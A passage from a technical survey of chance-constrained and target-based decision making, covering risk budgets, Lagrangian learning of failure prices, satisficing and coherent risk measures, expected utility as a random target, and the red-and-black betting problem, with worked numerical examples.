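w · P(G ≥ −1) + (1 − w) · P(G ≥ 0).

Always choosing a is best for w above 0.5, while choosing a after a gain and b after a loss is best for w below 0.5. These policies give the pairs (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.75), and the straight line between them is the trade-off curve. The query for 0.85 and 0.6 lies just below the line, so a mixture of the two policies satisfies it. However, no weight makes the mixture score higher than both policies. All three score 0.75 at w = 0.5, and one of the deterministic policies scores more at any other weight. An agent that maximised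 a weighted sum would therefore never need to randomise, although the query requires it.

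## Requiring a success probability and minimising cost

A percentile query is the problem of deciding whether some policy meets a set of requirements. If several policies do, the planner can choose among them by cost or expected return. For example, a driver might insist on a 95% chance of catching her plane, then take the cheapest route that gives her that chance. Researchers call such problems chance-constrained MDPs, but use the name for three different constraints.

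| What must hold with the required probability | Example | What the agent keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| The return reaches a target | A grid operator keeps the total overload on its lines within a limit | State and remaining target |
| The agent reaches a goal state | A courier delivers a parcel | State |
| The agent never enters a failure state | A car never touches the wall | State and whether it has already failed |

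### The highest mean at a required probability

Xu and Mannor maximise E[G] subject to P(G ≥ τ) ≥ α. Their enlarged MDP already gives a final reward of 1 for reaching the target. They add a second final reward equal to the total return, so its expected value is the mean return. A linear program of the kind used for percentile queries can then maximise the mean return subject to one constraint on the probability. The running time is pseudo-polynomial for integer rewards.

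In the two-step example, suppose the agent wants the highest mean subject to P(G ≥ 0) ≥ 0.6. After a gain, it chooses a, which secures the target and has the higher mean. If it chooses b with probability q after a loss, then

P(G ≥ 0) = 0.5 + 0.25q and E[G] = −0.25q.

The requirement holds when q is at least 0.4, so the best mean is −0.1. The only deterministic policy that meets the requirement chooses b after every loss. It succeeds 75% of the time, more than required, and has a mean of −0.25.

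Each extra constraint in a linear program allows at most one extra nonzero variable in the solution, so when only one probability is required, some optimal policy randomises in at most one augmented state.

The requirement applies at the start of the run. In the example, the agent is certain to succeed after a gain but succeeds only 20% of the time after a loss. If it applied the 60% requirement again after a loss, no action would meet it, since b succeeds half the time. The agent therefore has to keep to the plan it made at the start.

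### When more effort always helps

Suppose an agent chooses a whole number e of units of effort and succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−e). Each unit halves the probability of failure.

| Effort | Chance of success | Effort per percentage point gained by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.64 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 2.56 |

An agent that only maximises its probability of success always adds another unit of effort, because each unit raises that probability slightly. If the agent must instead succeed with probability at least 0.99 and otherwise minimises effort, it stops at 7 units. If it may also randomise, it can achieve exactly 0.99 by using 7 units with probability 0.72 and 6 units otherwise, which reduces its mean effort to 6.72 units.

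The randomising agent fails as often as the requirement permits. The same is generally true of an optimal policy when the cheapest policy fails too often. If a policy fails less often than permitted, the agent can save money by occasionally following the cheapest policy instead, and if it does so rarely enough, it still meets the requirement, so the original policy was not optimal. An optimal policy may fail less often than permitted if the cheapest policy already meets the requirement, or if the agent may not randomise and the available policies differ by jumps, such as the one from 6 units to 7.

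Someone who specifies a minimum of 99%, hoping for better, should therefore expect 99%. The guarantee also holds only before the coin is flipped. On the 28% of runs where the agent uses 6 units, its chance of success is only 98.4%, and it knows this before it starts work.

### Reaching the goal as late as possible

There may be no best policy when the requirement concerns a goal state and costs are discounted. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that minimises its discounted cost among the policies that reach its goal with the highest possible probability, rather than a chosen probability α.

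In their example, the agent can stay where it is for free or go to the goal at a cost of 1. If it goes with probability δ at each step, it arrives with probability 1 for any δ above 0. With a discount factor β, its expected cost is

δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

For β = 0.9, this is 0.91 when δ is 0.5, 0.53 when δ is 0.1 and 0.09 when δ is 0.01. The agent can always lower its cost by putting off the journey, but if it sets δ to 0 it never arrives. Without discounting, the journey would cost 1 whenever the agent made it, so delay would not lower the cost. A charge for waiting of more than 0.1 per step would also remove the incentive to delay here.

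Savas and colleagues prove that a stationary policy can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost. As in the method that puts probability before cost, the planner deletes every action that lowers the best achievable probability and finds the lowest-cost policy that uses the remaining actions. It then modifies this policy so that the agent occasionally takes the other remaining actions, which ensures that it reaches the goal with the highest achievable probability. If the policy must be both stationary and deterministic, the agent in the example has to leave at once. Deciding whether any such policy keeps the cost below a given level is NP-complete.

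### Dividing a risk budget

A limit on failure states usually covers a whole mission. As with several separate requirements, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step, by the union bound (Boole's inequality). The agent therefore meets the requirement if this sum is at most Δ = 1 − α, the permitted probability of failure. Control engineers call the division of Δ among the steps risk allocation. Ono and Williams explain in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that Δ cannot be zero in their problem because normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so some chance of failure always remains.

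The simplest allocation gives every step the same share of the risk, such as 0.02% for each of 50 steps when Δ is 1%. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* describes this as the usual assumption in earlier work on its problem and optimises the shares instead. Ono and Williams illustrate the benefit with a race car that can turn a corner faster by taking a more dangerous line. Their planner uses one stage to divide the risk and another to find the best controls for that division.

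Suppose the car's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the driver can accept a total risk of 1% of hitting the wall over one corner and one straight. If the risk is split equally, the driver must aim to stay 25.8 cm from the wall in both places. If the corner gets 0.9% and the straight 0.1%, the margins are 23.7 cm and 30.9 cm. The car can then cut the corner more closely, and the wider margin on the straight doesn't slow the car down.

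The union bound is conservative because it counts a run once for every step at which the agent is in a failure state. This makes little difference if failures are rare and independent. With a risk of 0.02% at each of 50 steps, the sum is 1% and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.995%. But if a rover that drives into a sand pit stays there for ten steps, the sum counts that run ten times, so a 1% limit on the sum allows only 0.1% of runs to end in the pit.

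*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) avoids the overcount by adding two markers to the state. The first equals 1 as long as the agent has never failed, and the second equals 1 only at the step of its first failure. A run can have only one first failure, so the expected sum of the second marker equals the probability of ever failing, even for endless runs. However, further failures don't count towards the constraint, so an agent that has failed once considers only cost from then on.

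The risk budget must cover the whole run, because a fresh 1% allowance at each of 100 steps can add up to a 63% risk. A single budget makes planning harder, because the risk an agent can take in one situation depends on the risk it plans to take in all the others. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives this as the reason earlier algorithms needed strong heuristics or could handle at most millions of states.

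*RAO\** (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) deals with agents that cannot observe their state exactly, such as a crew restoring a power network without knowing where all the faults are. The algorithm searches forward through possible actions and observations. For each branch, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the risk still to come, and it discards the branch if even this estimate is too high. It returns deterministic policies, which avoid the awkwardness of random choice but may leave some of the permitted risk unused.

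### Choosing where to land on Mars

Mission planners already use such requirements. Before NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a set level, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct each trajectory. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes this practice and proposes a method that would let a spacecraft manage such risks itself.

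The method adds a penalty λ for every step in a failure state and minimises the expected cost including these penalties. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP. The planner doesn't have to divide Δ among the steps explicitly, because the agent takes risks where they reduce the expected cost most. The total risk never rises as λ rises, so the planner can search for the smallest λ that keeps the sum of the step risks within Δ. The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds.

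Ono and colleagues first tested the method on a vehicle that had to cross a 100 × 100 grid with obstacles in 50 steps.

| Failures permitted per 10,000 runs | Upper bound from the sum of step risks | Failures in 10,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a 10% limit) | 870 | 805 |
| 100 (a 1% limit) | 95 | 81 |
| 10 (a 0.1% limit) | 9 | 6 |

The small difference between the last two columns comes from the union bound. The six failures in the last row are too few for a precise estimate.

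In the Mars test, the spacecraft can correct its course three times before landing, and the cost is the distance the rover must then drive to visit its scientific targets. The map was made from satellite images of a real site and contains four million possible landing positions.

| Permitted risk | Risk used | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

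With a risk limit of 0.1%, the planner uses less than a sixth of the permitted risk. When the penalty on failure reaches about 800, the planner switches from one scientific target to another with fewer rocks nearby, and no penalty gives a risk in between. The same kind of jump occurred earlier between 6 and 7 units of effort. Choosing randomly between the two targets could use up the remaining risk, but it would gain little, because Ono and colleagues' error bound implies that the expected drive could be at most 0.67 m shorter.

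In the first row, the planner uses all the risk it is allowed and gains little. Compared with a limit of 0.01%, a limit of 1% makes a failed landing about 100 times as likely but shortens the expected drive by less than 8 m. The planner settles on a penalty of 725, which makes one failed landing equivalent to 725 m of driving. Anyone asked to value the rover would have chosen a higher figure. A designer can catch such cases by solving the problem for several limits and comparing the costs, as Ono and colleagues did here.

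### Learning the price of failure

An agent that learns from experience can adjust the price as it goes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard method for limits on expected cost, which looks for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve a problem of the form

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[G] − λ (P(failure) − Δ),

here with a probability of failure as the expected cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while it keeps within it. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues brought this approach to chance constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2018).

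In the effort example, the agent minimises e + λ · 2^(−e), and after each round of training λ changes by P(failure) − 0.01. The seventh unit of effort lowers the probability of failure by 1/128, so the agent uses it only when λ is above 128. If λ starts at 0, the agent begins with no effort, and λ takes about 13,000 rounds to reach 128. With one run per round, the agent fails about 260 times in that time, twice as often as a 1% limit would allow. It spends most of those rounds at 6 units, where the excess risk is so small that λ rises very slowly.

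After that, λ hovers around 128. When λ is slightly higher, the agent uses 7 units and fails less often than the limit allows, so λ falls. When λ is slightly lower, the agent uses 6 units and fails too often, so λ rises. Over many rounds, the agent uses 7 units 72% of the time, so its average risk is the permitted 1%. But if training stops at a random moment, there is a 28% chance that the final policy uses 6 units and breaks the limit.

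Cordiano and colleagues note that earlier methods met the limit only by mixing policies or on average over the learning process. They prove that their algorithm converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. No algorithm could achieve this in the effort example, because no deterministic choice has a mean effort of 6.72. Their method is designed for continuous states and controls, where an agent can often adjust its risk gradually. It trains offline with a known model, so failures during training harm nobody.

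*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) says that multiplier methods generally solve the original problem only approximately. It proves that its own multiplier method is exact under certain conditions, and says that approaches such as Chow and colleagues' could not establish a meaningful relation between the original problem and its multiplier form.

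### Requirements that no policy can meet

In the two-step example, no policy reaches a total of 0 with probability 0.8, because the highest achievable probability is 0.75. A planner can detect this by first maximising the probability, but for targets on the return, this maximisation is the NP-hard problem from earlier sections. Xu and Mannor therefore conclude that the constrained problem is NP-hard too. Ono and colleagues' planner first minimises the sum of the step risks and reports the problem as infeasible if the minimum is above Δ. Since the sum can overstate the risk, this check may reject a requirement that some policy could meet.

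Over an endless run, any fixed risk per step eventually leads to failure, even if it is only one in a million. A limit on the risk of ever failing can be met only if the risk of a first failure at each step falls quickly enough over time. Cordiano and colleagues show that this can happen even when disturbances are unbounded, for example if they shrink as the system approaches its resting point.

A learning agent may not notice that a requirement is infeasible. Suppose the required success probability is 0.99, but effort e succeeds with probability 0.98 × (1 − 2^(−e)), which never reaches 0.99. The agent always fails more often than allowed, so λ rises without limit. Each doubling of λ makes the agent add another unit of effort, so its effort also grows without limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which concerns automated driving, detects infeasibility by learning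 a separate multiplier for each state. It treats a value of zero as safe, a positive value up to a set threshold as on the boundary of safety, and a higher value as a sign that the constraint cannot be met.

The designer must also decide what the agent should do instead. One option is to rank the requirements by importance and add them in that order until the next one would make the problem infeasible, as Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Their thresholds apply to expected returns, which include the probability of success if success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0. They also discuss requirements relative to the best achievable result, such as arriving "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". Such a requirement can always be met. For a probability, it could be a chance of success within five percentage points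 of the maximum.

### When the probability is only an estimate

A policy that uses its whole allowance has no room for error. Suppose the agent in the effort example believes that each unit halves the probability of failure, but each unit actually leaves 55% of it. Its mixture of 6 and 7 units then fails 1.9% of the time instead of 1%. Even if its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, a planner that chooses the lowest-cost policy that seems safe enough will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated.

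*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* addresses this for an agent that must keep a discounted cost within a budget d. The learner samples every action in every state n times, typically in a simulator, and works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the samples. It then calculates the chance of going over budget for each state, step and remaining budget, using the least favourable of these probabilities each time and rounding costs up and the budget down. With high probability, the resulting upper bounds hold simultaneously for every policy it considers, so they remain valid for a policy it picks after seeing the data.

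The price is a safety margin ρ. The learner finds a policy that keeps to the original limit, and whose return is within about ε of the best policy that stays at least ρ below the limit under the rounded costs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is of the order of

|S| |A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do much better in the worst case. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states, and that a solver is available for the planning problem, which is itself NP-hard.

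If no policy passes the stricter test, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED". The requirement may still be feasible, since a policy might pass with more data.

A second algorithm in the same paper learns directly from runs and then tests the final policy on fresh ones. It accepts the policy only if the observed failure rate plus ρ/2 is within the limit. For a limit of 1%, a margin ρ of 0.5% and 95% confidence, this takes about 295,000 test runs. In the effort example, a policy using 7 units would usually fail the test, because its true risk of 0.78% is too close to the limit, while one using 8 units would pass. The agent would use an extra unit of effort because it doesn't know the exact probabilities. The test is designed for failure rates of any size, and a test designed for rare failures would need far fewer runs.

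The main experiment used a simulated power network with 14 nodes and a battery. The probability that discounted line overloads exceed a budget of 0.3 had to be at most 15%. The comparison method instead limited the expected overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. This guarantees the original requirement by Markov's inequality, because if the overload exceeded 0.3 with probability above 15%, its average would be above 0.045. But it also rules out some policies that meet the requirement.

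With 5,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm with the probability limit found the best policy in all 60 trials. The comparison method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge of the network, its return would be 4.455, about 0.2% less than the 4.464 achieved with the probability limit. The main advantage of constraining the probability directly in this experiment was therefore that the learner needed much less data.

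## The target as a utility function, and its place among risk measures

P(G ≥ τ) is the expected value of a utility U(G) that is 0 below the target τ and 1 at or above it, so an agent that maximises this probability maximises expected utility. Limiting the probability of a large overload on a power network likewise limits an expected value, but it is a different requirement from limiting the average overload.

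### Checking the axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The target criterion meets all of them, because every lottery has a success probability and a mixture's success probability is the weighted average of those of its parts.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
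- Transitivity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
- Independence, which came up earlier: mixing a third lottery into both P and Q does not change their ranking.
- Continuity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q and another is worse. With success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, giving P a weight of 0.6 yields 0.58, and a weight of 0.4 yields 0.42.

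A quantile objective violates independence. For example, an agent that compares medians prefers a 60% chance of €10 (median €10) to a certain €4. Now suppose that each option has a 40% chance of being void and paying nothing. The gamble then pays €10 with probability 0.36, so its median is 0, while the other option pays €4 with probability 0.6, so its median is still €4. The agent reverses its ranking, although the change affects both options equally. An agent with a target of €10 prefers the gamble in both cases.

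Requiring a minimum success probability also violates independence. If independence holds, a mixture of two lotteries cannot be better than both. But the two-step agent that needed a 60% chance of reaching 0 did best by mixing two policies, always choosing a and choosing b after every loss. The first policy alone fails the requirement, and the second has a lower mean than the mixture.

A utility of G plus a bonus of 1 for success would not explain this agent's choice. Both policies and all their mixtures would score 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the mixture that meets the requirement. The bonus that produces this tie also depends on which policies are available, whereas a utility function is supposed to stay the same when the options change.

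### Any bounded utility as a random target

The identity also works in the other direction. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, start from a bounded utility function that never falls as the outcome improves, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. If it is continuous from the right, it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, so some random number V satisfies P(V ≤ x) = U(x). If V is independent of the return, then

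P(G ≥ V) = Σ P(G = x) P(V ≤ x) = Σ P(G = x) U(x) = E[U(G)].

Maximising expected utility is therefore equivalent to maximising the probability of reaching a random target V. The utility function is a step function when V always equals τ.

Suppose the target V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A return of x reaches it with probability x/100 if x is in this range, so the utility is linear there and the agent maximises its expected return. It prefers a 60% chance of 100 to a certain 50, because the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.5. Outside the range, the utility is flat. The agent prefers a certain 60 to a 50% chance of 150, although the gamble has a mean of 75, because a return of 150 is no more useful to it than 100.

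Other distributions of the target give other attitudes to risk. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) considers groups whose members each have an independent target. Suppose two managers each have a target spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they compare a certain 50 with a coin toss that yields 0 or 100.

| The plan must satisfy | Utility of x | Certain 50 | Coin toss |
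|---|---|---|---|
| One particular manager | x/100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both managers | (x/100)² | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| At least one manager | 1 − (1 − x/100)² | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each manager alone is neutral towards risk. If both must be satisfied, the higher of the two targets counts, so the group prefers to gamble. If one is enough, the lower target counts and the group avoids risk. In general, an agent avoids risk when low targets are most likely, because a modest return probably meets them. A target that probably lies close to the agent's present wealth gives an S-shaped utility, so the agent takes risks over losses and is cautious over gains. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that this matches prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

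Random targets also help explain why an agent with an exponential utility need not remember its past rewards. Suppose the probability that the target exceeds x is 2^(−x/10) for every x ≥ 0. If the agent loses 10 and no total falls below 0, the probability of failure doubles for every option, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Castagnoli and Li Calzi characterise exponential utilities by a related property, that raising the target by a given amount changes every lottery's score by the same factor.

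### What the equivalence proves

An agent can be described as pursuing a target and still want as much as it can get. A firm that maximises expected profit between 0 and €1 billion also maximises its chance of reaching a target drawn uniformly at random from that range, and it values the last euro as much as the first. Bordley and LiCalzi contrast their agent, which looks for the action most likely to meet its target, with Simon's satisficer, which takes the first action that does. They prove that if an agent obeys Savage's axioms, a standard set for decisions with subjective probabilities, nobody can tell from its choices whether it maximises expected utility or the probability of reaching an uncertain target. They regard the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of convenience.

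They argue that targets are often more convenient than utilities. The usual way to measure the utility of x is to ask which probability p makes someone indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p is not the probability of any observable event, but with a target it becomes the probability that x is good enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could stand for the value of walking away from the decision, a minimum level that the agent does not know exactly, or what someone in the agent's position could fairly expect, but they admit that none of these fully convinces them.

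Castagnoli and Li Calzi's paper gives a fixed target less support than Xu and Mannor's citation of it suggests. The axioms in the paper's appendix require a stronger form of continuity than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do. The utility function for a fixed target violates this requirement because it is a step function, which jumps at the target. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow a fixed target, but they also allow every other utility function, so they give no reason to prefer a fixed target.

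The equivalence also requires a bounded utility. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, trace expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution of the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it shows heads and receives $2ᵏ if the first head is on toss k. Each possible k contributes $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. No random target reproduces valuation by expected payoff, because the target would have to be spread evenly over an infinite range, which is impossible. An agent whose target is spread evenly between 0 and $1 billion would value the game at about $31. An agent with a fixed target of $100 succeeds only if the first six tosses are tails, which has probability 1/64, so it would prefer a 2% chance of $100.

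Finally, the target must be independent of the return. Suppose a stock index returns 0% or 10% with equal probability, and an investor wants to do at least as well. One fund always returns one percentage point more than the index. Another returns 1% or 11% with equal probability, independently of the index. The two funds have the same distribution of returns, so any utility function for returns gives them the same expected utility. But the first fund always meets the target, while the second meets it only 75% of the time. Changing the units sometimes removes this dependence. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest expressing a salary and the income someone needs in real terms if inflation affects both.

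### What a step ignores

A step utility depends only on whether the return reaches the target, not on the size of the shortfall or excess. Suppose the target is 0. Lottery X gives +1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. Lottery Y gives +2 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise.

| Criterion | X | Y | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(G ≥ 0) | 0.95 | 0.90 | X |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −9.5 | −1 | Y |
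| Exponential utility, λ = −0.1 | −2.06 | 1.66 | Y |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | −1.10 | 1.66 | Y |

X would still score 0.95 if its loss were 2,000 instead of 20, and Y would still score 0.90 if its gain were 2,000 instead of 2. Ignoring the size of losses and gains is right for the driver if missing her plane by a minute is as bad for her as missing it by an hour, but wrong for an investor who has to live on what is left.

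Mean-variance has its own weakness, because it treats unusually large gains as risk. With the weight used in the table, a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 scores 10 − 0.05 × 900 = −35, so the agent would refuse it. An agent that maximises a threshold probability might be indifferent to the ticket but would never prefer to refuse it, because an option that is at least as good in every case is at least as likely to reach the target.

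CVaR, the average of the worst share β of outcomes, ignores gains outside that share. It can also be the same whether or not that share includes an extreme loss. For example, CVaR is −10 if the worst 10% of outcomes all equal −10, or if nine tenths of them equal −1 and the rest equal −91. *Risk Measures Based on Target Risk Profiles* (Alexander, Laudagé and Sass, 2024) discusses a measure that compares the average loss with a chosen limit at every β. If the limits were 10 for the worst 10% and 30 for the worst 1%, the second set of outcomes would exceed the limit for the worst 1% by 61.

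Unlike a threshold probability, CVaR is not an expected utility. One can write it as

CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(η − G, 0)]/β }.

For any fixed η, the expression in braces is an expected utility that penalises returns below η. But the best η is the β-quantile of the lottery, so the utility function depends on the lottery. The title of Street (2009), *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, refers to this dependence.

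### Two loans and value-at-risk

In finance, a risk measure ρ usually gives the amount of capital a position needs. *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (Huang, 2018) lists the four properties of a coherent risk measure, a concept Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999.

- Monotonicity: a position that does at least as well in every case needs no more capital.
- Translation: adding a certain amount of cash lowers the required capital by that amount.
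- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its required capital.
- Convexity: a blend of two positions needs no more capital than the corresponding average of their requirements.

A positively homogeneous risk measure is convex if and only if it is subadditive, meaning that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Under subadditivity, combining two positions never increases the total capital required.

Value-at-risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount of capital that covers the loss with probability at least 95%. It has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each of which loses €100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing.

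| Position | Chance of a loss | Value-at-risk, 95% | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 4% | €0 | €80 |
| Both loans | 7.84% | €100 | €103.20 |

Each loan alone needs no capital, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance of at least one loss across both is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so together they need €100. A bank could avoid this requirement by putting the loans in separate subsidiaries, although the risk would be the same. If capital were instead set by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is CVaR expressed as a loss, separating the loans would raise the requirement from €103.20 to €160.

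If returns are jointly normal, value-at-risk at this level is subadditive, because it depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. Subadditivity can fail when losses are rare and large.

A target has the same effect on an agent's choices. Suppose a lender can lend €200 to one borrower or €100 to each of two, and each borrower independently repays in full with probability 96% and otherwise repays nothing. If the lender's target is to lose nothing, it lends to one borrower, because that succeeds with probability 96% and lending to two succeeds with probability 92.16%. If its target is to lose no more than €100, it lends to two, because the probability of success is still 96% with one borrower but rises to 99.84% with two.

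### Smoothing the step and penalising the shortfall

One fix is to replace the step with a ramp, which is equivalent to making the target slightly uncertain. If the target is spread evenly between −5 and 5, returns of −1, +1 and +2 have utilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Lottery X then scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and lottery Y scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, so the agent now prefers Y. But if the target is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ramp is too narrow to change the ranking. Any such ramp is also flat at both ends, so losses of 20 and 2,000 still count the same.

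Another repair is to minimise the average amount by which the return falls short of the target, E[max(τ − G, 0)]. This equals 1 for X and 0.1 for Y, and the penalty keeps growing as losses grow. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising E[min(G, τ)], which is also an expected utility and still gives no value to any excess above the target.

The penalty can lower the probability of success. In the two-step example with a target of 0, suppose the agent has just lost 1. Action a certainly leaves it 1 short, while b leaves it 0 or 3 short with equal probability, an average shortfall of 1.5, so the agent chooses a. It also chooses a after a gain, so its probability of success is 0.5 instead of 0.75. Under both repairs, the utility is neither linear nor exponential, so the agent must still track its accumulated reward.

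### Satisficing measures

Brown and Sim proposed a more general approach in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, which scores a position by how well it can achieve a stated goal. Huang restates their definition. A satisficing measure gives each position a score between 0 and a maximum, here 1, and must satisfy four conditions:

- a position that always reaches the target scores 1;
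- a position that always misses it scores 0;
- a position that does at least as well in every case scores at least as high;
- the score doesn't jump when someone adds a vanishingly small certain gain.

P(G ≥ τ) meets these conditions. P(G > τ) does not, since a certain return of exactly τ would score 0 instead of 1.

Brown and Sim show that satisficing measures are dual to families of risk measures. Given risk measures that become stricter as a level k rises, the score of a position is the highest k at which its risk relative to the target τ is acceptable. If the risk measures are values-at-risk, the score is the threshold probability. If they are CVaRs, the score is 1 − β for the smallest β at which the worst share β of outcomes averages at least τ. *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures* (2012) gives a similar description of a broader class of preferences that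 includes expected utility.

With a target of 0, lottery Y scores 0.85 on the CVaR version because the worst 15% of its outcomes, a 10% chance of −1 and a 5% chance of +2, average 0. Lottery X scores 0 because even its overall mean is below 0. Y's score also implies that its expected return stays at or above 0 as long as no outcome is more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as likely as the agent believes. In the worst case at that limit, Y loses 1 with probability 2/3 and gains 2 with probability 1/3.

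This version rewards diversification. If two positions both score at least k, their risks at every level below k are acceptable. By convexity, so is the risk of any blend of the two, so the blend also scores at least k. *A Goal Programming Model with Satisfaction Function for Risk Management* (2012) reports that this kind of condition, quasiconvexity, describes diversification better than convexity does for measures without the translation property. The threshold probability does not meet this condition. Each of the two loans has a 96% chance of losing nothing, but an equal blend of the two has only a 92.16% chance.

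Huang adds that convex optimisation can handle suitable satisficing measures, whereas value-at-risk leads to difficult combinatorial problems. However, the CVaR version cannot guide the choice of policy when every available mean is below the target. It also cannot do so in the two-step example with a target of 0, where no policy has a mean above 0. All four policies score 0, even though one of them would give an agent that urgently needs to reach 0 a 75% chance of success.

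Satisficing measures can also depart from expected utility. *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory* (Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, 2009) presents this as an advantage, because its approach accommodates a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer €1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people often prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from both options, so the independence axiom of expected utility requires the same ranking in both pairs. With a target of €300,000, the CVaR version reproduces the pattern, but the threshold probability does not.

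| Option | Threshold probability | CVaR version |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 10% of €5 million, 89% of €1 million | 0.99 | 0.986 |
| 11% of €1 million | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10% of €5 million | 0.10 | 0.043 |

Whether this counts in favour of the measure depends on whether one regards the Allais pattern as reasonable. But no satisficing measure can both reward diversification and rank lotteries by expected utility. A satisficing measure must give every certain return at or above the target the top score and every certain return below it the bottom score. If it also ranks by expected utility, its utility function can have only two values, with a step at the target. It then ranks lotteries in the same way as the threshold probability, which does not reward diversification.

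## Why goal-seeking gamblers bet everything

An agent that maximises the probability of reaching a target may do best to put all its money on one bet, because this objective does not reward diversification. *How to Gamble If You Must* (Dubins, Savage and Sudderth, first published in 1965) asks the reader to imagine being in a casino with $1,000 and desperately needing $10,000 by morning. Any smaller sum is worthless, so the gambler's utility is a step function that jumps at $10,000.

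### Red-and-black

The simplest version of this problem is called red-and-black, after the colour bets in roulette. A gambler has *x* units of money and wants to reach *a* units. On each bet she can stake any amount up to what she has. She wins an amount equal to her stake with probability *p* and loses the stake with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The bets are independent, and she continues until she reaches her goal or goes broke.

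She could play in two opposite ways.

- Timid play: she stakes one unit every time.
- Bold play: she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

Suppose she has 8 units and wants 16. The table compares four stake sizes, assuming she keeps the same stake until the game ends.

| Stake | Chance of success, p = 0.45 | Chance of success, p = 0.55 | Average total staked |
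|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (timid) | 0.167 | 0.833 | 53.2 |
| 2 units | 0.309 | 0.691 | 30.5 |
| 4 units | 0.401 | 0.599 | 15.8 |
| 8 units (bold) | 0.450 | 0.550 | 8 |

Larger stakes raise a gambler's chance of reaching her target when the odds are against her and lower it when they are in her favour. Siegrist, in an article also called *How to Gamble If You Must*, proves that this holds whenever she doubles a constant stake, and that the size of the stake makes no difference when her probability of winning each bet is exactly one half.

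The last column explains why. Each unit she stakes changes her expected fortune by p − q = 2p − 1, which is a loss of 0.1 when p is 0.45. She ends with either a units or nothing, so her expected final fortune is a times her chance of success. Two formulas in Random's *Red and Black*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, therefore combine to give

P(success) = [x − (1 − 2p) × average total staked] / a.

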